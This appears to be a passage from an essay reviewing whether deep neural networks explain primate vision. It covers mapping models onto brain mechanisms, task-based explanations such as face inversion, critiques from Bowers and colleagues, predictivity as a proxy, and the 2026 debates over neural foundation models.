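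Stating how a model maps onto a mechanism is useful even before anyone has tested the mapping. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026), which concerns simulations of interacting agents, treats a stated mapping as the difference between a phenomenal model and a plausible candidate for the mechanism. A mapping can also remain unconfirmed through no fault of the modeller. *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience* (2020) points out that many mechanistic models represent processes that researchers can't measure at the same time as the phenomenon, sometimes even in principle. The compact model of the dot-preferring neuron is a plausible candidate in this sense, but a regression on a whole layer usually isn't, because it comes with no claim about what the weights represent.

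### A looser mapping

Rosa Cao, a philosopher at Stanford, wrote the main defence of networks as explanations with Yamins. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, accept that a model should map onto a mechanism, but argue that every such mapping leaves details out. Experimenters leave them out too. When they average a site's spikes over many showings, they assume that the exact timing of each spike doesn't matter for what they want to explain. The usual description of a neuron in visual cortex is just as simplified:

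firing rate = N(Σ aⱼ × rⱼ + b)

where rⱼ is the firing rate of input neuron j, aⱼ is the strength of its connection, b is a constant and N is a simple function such as a threshold. If two inputs fire at 10 and 6 spikes per second, with strengths of 2 and −1 and a constant of −4, the neuron fires at 20 − 6 − 4 = 10 spikes per second. If the inhibitory input rises to 18, the sum is −2 and the neuron falls silent. A network unit does the same calculation. Cao and Yamins concede that real neurons don't follow the formula exactly, but add that many analyses in experimental neuroscience would be wrong to the same extent.

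Their revised rule, 3M++, has two requirements. The model must be "runnable", meaning it keeps enough of the causal structure to reproduce the phenomenon when run. Researchers must also map the model to a brain by the same principles they use to map one individual's brain to another's. Inter-animal transforms put this second requirement into practice. Under 3M++ a network doesn't need a unit for every neuron, since one monkey's brain wouldn't have a counterpart for every neuron in another's either.

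A model can meet both requirements and still have the wrong mechanism. If it reproduces a phenomenon, its causes are sufficient to produce that phenomenon, but other causes may be sufficient too. For example, the recurrent layer and the stack of five copies that replaces it both run and give the same final answer to every picture, although their mechanisms differ.

Two macaques have the same kind of visual system, so a map between them only has to account for individual differences. Nobody designed it to detect a different mechanism, which is a problem when researchers use the same kind of map to compare a network with a brain. For example, a simple linear formula converts the readings of a mercury thermometer in Celsius to those of one in Fahrenheit. A linear formula can also approximate the readings of a mercury thermometer from those of an electrical one, which measures the resistance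 of a platinum wire. If researchers assumed that any thermometer linearly related to a mercury one worked the same way, they would wrongly conclude that the electrical one contains mercury.

Cao and Yamins could answer that a network has to match the brain at several stages, not just in its output, and that is a much harder condition for a rival mechanism to meet by accident. It still concerns the states that pictures produce. Causal abstraction, the theory that *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies to claims about what a system computes, sets a stricter standard. Suppose that one map, m, turns V4 activity v into the activity of a middle layer, and another map, M, turns IT activity into the activity of a late layer. If f is what the brain does between V4 and IT, and g is what the network does between the two layers, the network matches this step only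 if

M(f(v)) = g(m(v))

for every state v that an experimenter could impose on V4, including states that no picture would cause.

For example, suppose that V4 carries two signals, A and B, that are always equal when the monkey looks at photographs. An IT neuron follows signal A, while the matching network unit follows signal B, so the network predicts the neuron perfectly on photographs. If a researcher then uses an electrode to raise signal A from 1 to 3 while signal B stays at 1, the neuron's response rises to 3 but the network still predicts 1. Stimulation experiments such as Mehrer and colleagues' are early attempts at this kind of check. Sexton and Love's insertion of V4 recordings into a network is a partial test, because it intervenes only on the network.

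Cao and Yamins, writing before much of the relevant evidence existed, concluded only that deep networks can in some cases be reasonably good abstract mechanistic models. Thobani and colleagues, a group that includes both of them, now propose taking the kind of map used to predict one animal's brain from another's and applying it in both directions between network and brain. Muzellec and Kar found that IT sites predict many network units badly. By the standard that the networks' own defenders propose, this counts against today's networks, even if having too few electrodes explains part of the result.

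### What a task can explain

A mechanism explains how a neuron comes to respond as it does. Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023) argue in *Using Artificial Neural Networks to Ask "Why" Questions of Minds and Brains* that networks are especially suited to studying why brains have neurons that respond that way. A researcher trains a network on a task and checks whether it develops a property that people also have. If it does, and networks trained on other tasks don't, the property is probably a consequence of the task.

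Dobs, Kanwisher and colleagues compared networks trained on different tasks to study the face inversion effect. People find upside-down faces harder to recognise, and the loss is greater than for most other objects. Networks trained to recognise individual faces showed the same effect. Networks trained to recognise objects did not, even when the researchers also trained them to detect faces and matched their amount of experience with faces. A network trained to tell cars apart did worse on upside-down cars, and networks trained on upside-down faces did worse on upright ones. So the effect seems to come from learning to tell similar things apart in one orientation, rather than from anything specific to faces.

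This is good evidence because the property appeared or disappeared when the researchers changed the task. There is no such evidence that IT responds as it does because it serves object recognition, since networks trained on other tasks share most of the patterns that match the brain. In the grid-cell networks, too, the task alone didn't produce the pattern.

An explanation of this kind can also be right when the network's mechanism is wrong. Sharks and dolphins both have streamlined bodies because both swim fast, though sharks have gills and dolphins have lungs. The demands of swimming explain their shared shape but not how either animal breathes.

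Inferring a shared mechanism from a shared task requires another premise, which Cao and Yamins supply in a companion paper. If a task is hard, few mechanisms can do it, so a brain and a network that both succeed probably work in similar ways. For example, if 400 designs could do an easy task, two independent random picks from them would match one time in 400. If only 5 designs could do a hard task, the picks would match one time in 5.

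The premise implies that harder tasks should produce closer matches to neural data. *Contravariance Theory* lists among the field's core results that networks match neural data better the better they do their task. That was true in 2014, but it no longer reliably holds for the most accurate networks. A defender could reply that labelling photographs is hard in the wrong way, because it rewards strategies that primates may not use. Or the premise may hold only for minimal solutions, the smallest systems that can do a task, which is how *Contravariance Theory* frames its claim. The largest image networks are hardly minimal. Researchers could test this second reply by checking whether a small network matches IT better than a large one that is equally accurate.

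### Experiments that change one thing at a time

*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023), by Jeffrey Bowers, Gaurav Malhotra and colleagues, is the best-known criticism of the whole approach. They argue that networks are considered the best models of human vision because they label photographs accurately and predict people's errors and brain responses on large sets of images. These tests don't show which features produce the predictions. Psychologists study vision by changing one property of a picture and holding the rest constant, and Bowers and colleagues claim that networks account for almost none of the results. They think a model should explain such experiments before anyone calls it a good model of vision.

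One example is uncrowding. People find it hard to tell whether two short vertical lines are slightly out of line when a square surrounds them. Adding more squares on either side makes the task easier, apparently because people then see the squares as a row and the lines as something separate. Ordinary convolutional networks get worse as squares are added. Scores on photographs would not reveal this difference, because photographs don't vary the number of squares while keeping everything else fixed.

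Bowers and colleagues call the evidence from natural images correlational. Showing a monkey a picture does cause the neural response that follows, but features within the pictures, such as texture and shape, are correlated with each other. Closed-loop experiments reduce this problem, but they change thousands of pixels together, in ways determined by the encoding model, so they don't isolate a property that a psychologist would name.

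Changing one property of a picture at a time misses any interactions between properties. If a picture has ten properties, each with three possible values, changing them one by one from a single starting picture takes 21 pictures, while testing every combination takes 59,049. Bradley Love and Robert Mok made a related objection in one of the many commentaries that *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published with the article. They recalled Allen Newell's complaint in the 1970s that psychologists were playing twenty questions with nature, and warned against replacing networks that can recognise objects with toy models that pass a checklist of laboratory findings.

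DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues complained that Bowers and colleagues offered no better model and were avoiding public benchmarks. Their point has some force, because many psychological theories can't take a photograph as input, so they make no prediction about a given picture that could be shown wrong. But the best available model can still be a poor one. DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues also said that Brain-Score would add more comparisons with people, which would answer part of Bowers and colleagues' criticism if those comparisons included experiments that change one property.

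Other commentators thought the article too pessimistic or not pessimistic enough. Felix Wichmann and colleagues wrote that networks change fast and often soon overcome their limitations, though they also wanted models to explain and not just predict. But Moshe Gur saw an unbridgeable gap between networks and visual cortex. Katherine Hermann and colleagues proposed training networks on tasks more like those people face before judging the networks.

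The face inversion result supports Hermann's group. Turning a face upside down changes one property, which is the kind of experiment Bowers and colleagues asked for. Networks trained on faces pass this test, while those trained on objects fail. The claim Bowers and colleagues make about psychological findings is therefore too strong for networks in general, though it fits standard object recognisers better. The claim still has some support, since Kar found in 2026 that even networks trained on video don't reproduce the motion aftereffect.

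Golan and colleagues (2023) gave the broadest reply in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language for expressing computational hypotheses*. A network that fails at uncrowding refutes a hypothesis about wiring and training, but it doesn't discredit neural networks in general, just as a false sentence doesn't discredit English. Golan and colleagues see such failures as driving the research forward, since the next network can express a better hypothesis.

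If deep networks are a language for writing hypotheses about vision, the failure of some networks is no reason to reject them all. By the same reasoning, a high score supports only the network that earned it, not the general claim that deep networks explain vision. A language that can express nearly any hypothesis also makes no predictions of its own. Whether it is the right language for studying vision depends on whether the hypotheses written in it improve. Adversarially robust networks steer IT neurons better than ordinary ones do, which is a reason to think the hypotheses are improving.

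In their response, Bowers and colleagues agreed with most commentators that networks will be important for modelling human vision. They still disagreed about what models are for and how to judge their resemblance to people, and blamed marketing hype for many unjustified claims.

### The missing premise

In the opinion piece that cites Goodhart's law, Schaeffer and colleagues, who trained the grid-cell networks, argue that the field wanted good models of the brain and adopted predictivity as a proxy for goodness without justifying it. Calling a network "better" because it predicts more variance assumes that predicting more variance makes it a better model of the brain.

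The argument from prediction to explanation is that if a network worked as the brain does, it would predict the brain's responses, and since it does predict them, it works as the brain does. This is the same fallacy as concluding from a wet street that it rained. In *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, Guest and Martin (2025) use formal logic to analyse how researchers reason about networks. They complain more generally that the field often doesn't follow its own arguments to the end.

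Still, a high predictivity score is some evidence that a network has the right mechanism, and the evidence is stronger when fewer wrong networks score highly. Suppose that 10 of 100 candidate networks have the right mechanism. If 9 of these 10 score highly and so do 54 of the other 90, a high score raises the chance that a network is right from 10% to 9/63, or 14%. On a harder test that the same 9 pass but only 5 of the other 90 do, the chance rises to 9/14, or 64%. Han and colleagues' experiments with known networks suggest that wrong networks often do well on the usual benchmarks, and the control experiments suggest that designed images are a harder test.

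The criticism that nobody argued for using prediction as a proxy for explanation applies more to the habit of ranking networks than to the whole field, because Cao and Yamins did argue for a link between the two, with conditions. A complete and correct model of IT would predict IT's responses, so there is a case for treating prediction as necessary, but that argument doesn't extend to simplified models. Cowley and colleagues' compact V4 models predict slightly less well than their giant ensemble, but only the compact models offer a circuit to look for, so always choosing the higher score would mean discarding the more explanatory model.

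### Facts and standards

Much of this dispute persists because the two sides mean different things by "explain". *Do DNNs explain the visual system*, by a group of philosophers and neuroscientists including Colaço, Poldrack and Craver, calls the question in its title ill-posed. It asks researchers to define explanation, name the phenomenon they want to explain, and state which features of the model they attribute to the brain. For example, no one attributes the number of units in a layer to cortex, and some modellers attribute the order of the layers but not the one-way flow of signals or the learning rule.

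Objections are easier to sort once a researcher specifies which features of the model the brain is supposed to share. If the claim is that the brain processes images in the same order as the model's layers, Sexton and Love's results are a serious objection, and Colaço and colleagues use them as an example. If the claim is only that the model and IT carry the same kind of information, those results hardly matter. The table groups the main disputes by what could settle them.

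| Dispute | What could end it |
|---|---|
| Do networks match neurons better as they get better at a task? | Scores from networks that differ in little but accuracy |
| Do people and networks react alike when one property of a picture changes? | The same experiment on both |
| Do a network's parts affect one another as the brain's do? | Silencing or stimulating cells, and making the same change in the network |
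| How much causal detail must an explanation include? | Agreement on a standard |
| Must a person be able to understand the model? | Agreement on a standard |

Colaço and colleagues regard the texture bias as an objection to particular networks, not to networks in general. That is reasonable for one failure in one design, but less so when a failure recurs across designs. Feather and colleagues found unrecognisable metamers in one leading network after another, which suggests that this failure is common to the kind of network researchers now build.

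*From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience* (2019) raises the worry that researchers are only replacing one complex system, the brain, with another, a network, "without understanding either". Colaço and colleagues separate two sources of that worry. A person may not understand how the network works, or what the fitted map from units to firing rates represents. Research into how networks work would help with the first problem but not the second. Colaço and colleagues also note that an idea one generation of scientists finds unintelligible can be routine for the next, so a model's obscurity today is weak evidence that it can never explain anything. In 2015 Kriegeskorte urged researchers to work out how networks transform their representations, but in the same paper he told them to prepare for mechanisms that elude "an intuitive understanding".

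### The debates of 2026

The argument has since moved from goal-driven networks, which learn a task, to foundation models of the brain, which learn directly from vast amounts of brain recordings. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and others released or began building such models in 2026, and several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that the models will keep improving with more data, as language models did.

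On 11 November 2026, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published an exchange between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault about whether models that successfully predict brain activity will also help explain it, and whether explaining it requires modelling the body. They planned to continue the discussion four days later at the Society for Neuroscience's annual meeting.

Foundation models can't show why the brain has a particular property. If a network trained to recognise faces develops the property, researchers can say it arose because of the task. A network trained to reproduce recordings would acquire it from the recordings, whatever its origin. Such a network may still help indirectly to explain how the brain sees. Cowley and colleagues, for example, needed their large, opaque ensemble to train the small models they then dissected.

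Nobody knows whether such compression will work beyond single neurons. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* contrasts these models with Newton's laws, which can be simplified enough to explain why a person on a spinning chair turns faster with their arms and legs pulled in. A model of many brain areas may have no description that short. Even a compact V4 model has thousands of parameters, while Hodgkin and Huxley's equations have only a handful.

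Whether vision needs a body is easier to test with experiments. A model without eye movements could perfectly predict recordings from monkeys that held their eyes still, but fail to predict recordings made while the animals look around. Fide and colleagues found that networks predict IT somewhat less well when the monkey has to act on what it sees.

Mineault described a related view a day after the exchange appeared, writing that systems neuroscience would have to change its approach drastically if brains and networks converged exactly on the same representations. He treats convergence as the default and looks for places where the two diverge, so a high score is the starting point of the research.

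Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, also accepts that engineers didn't build these systems to explain the brain. She proposes that neuroscientists treat them as biologists treat flies or mice, by disturbing and evolving them to see what changes. The comparison suits studies like the one on face inversion. But biologists can expect a mouse's neurons to resemble a person's because the two species share an ancestor. A network has no such ancestry, so researchers must establish the resemblance separately for each property they want to carry over.

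Konrad Kording, who co-wrote the reply that called networks a language, offered different advice in October 2026 in *Why We Systems Neuroscientists Should (Usually) Be Quietists*. In philosophy, a quietist declines to take sides in a dispute because they think doing so would achieve nothing. Kording thinks a recent analysis of the philosophy of NeuroAI gets things backwards.

That stance is reasonable for the last two rows of the table. A laboratory can fit models, design images and silence cells without deciding what counts as an explanation, and the decision wouldn't change any of its measurements. But the stance is hard to combine with some common claims. When Yamins and colleagues wrote in 2014 that optimisation for a task shaped the brain's mechanisms, they made a claim about causes in the brain. Such a claim needs evidence whether or not the researcher discusses what "explain" means.
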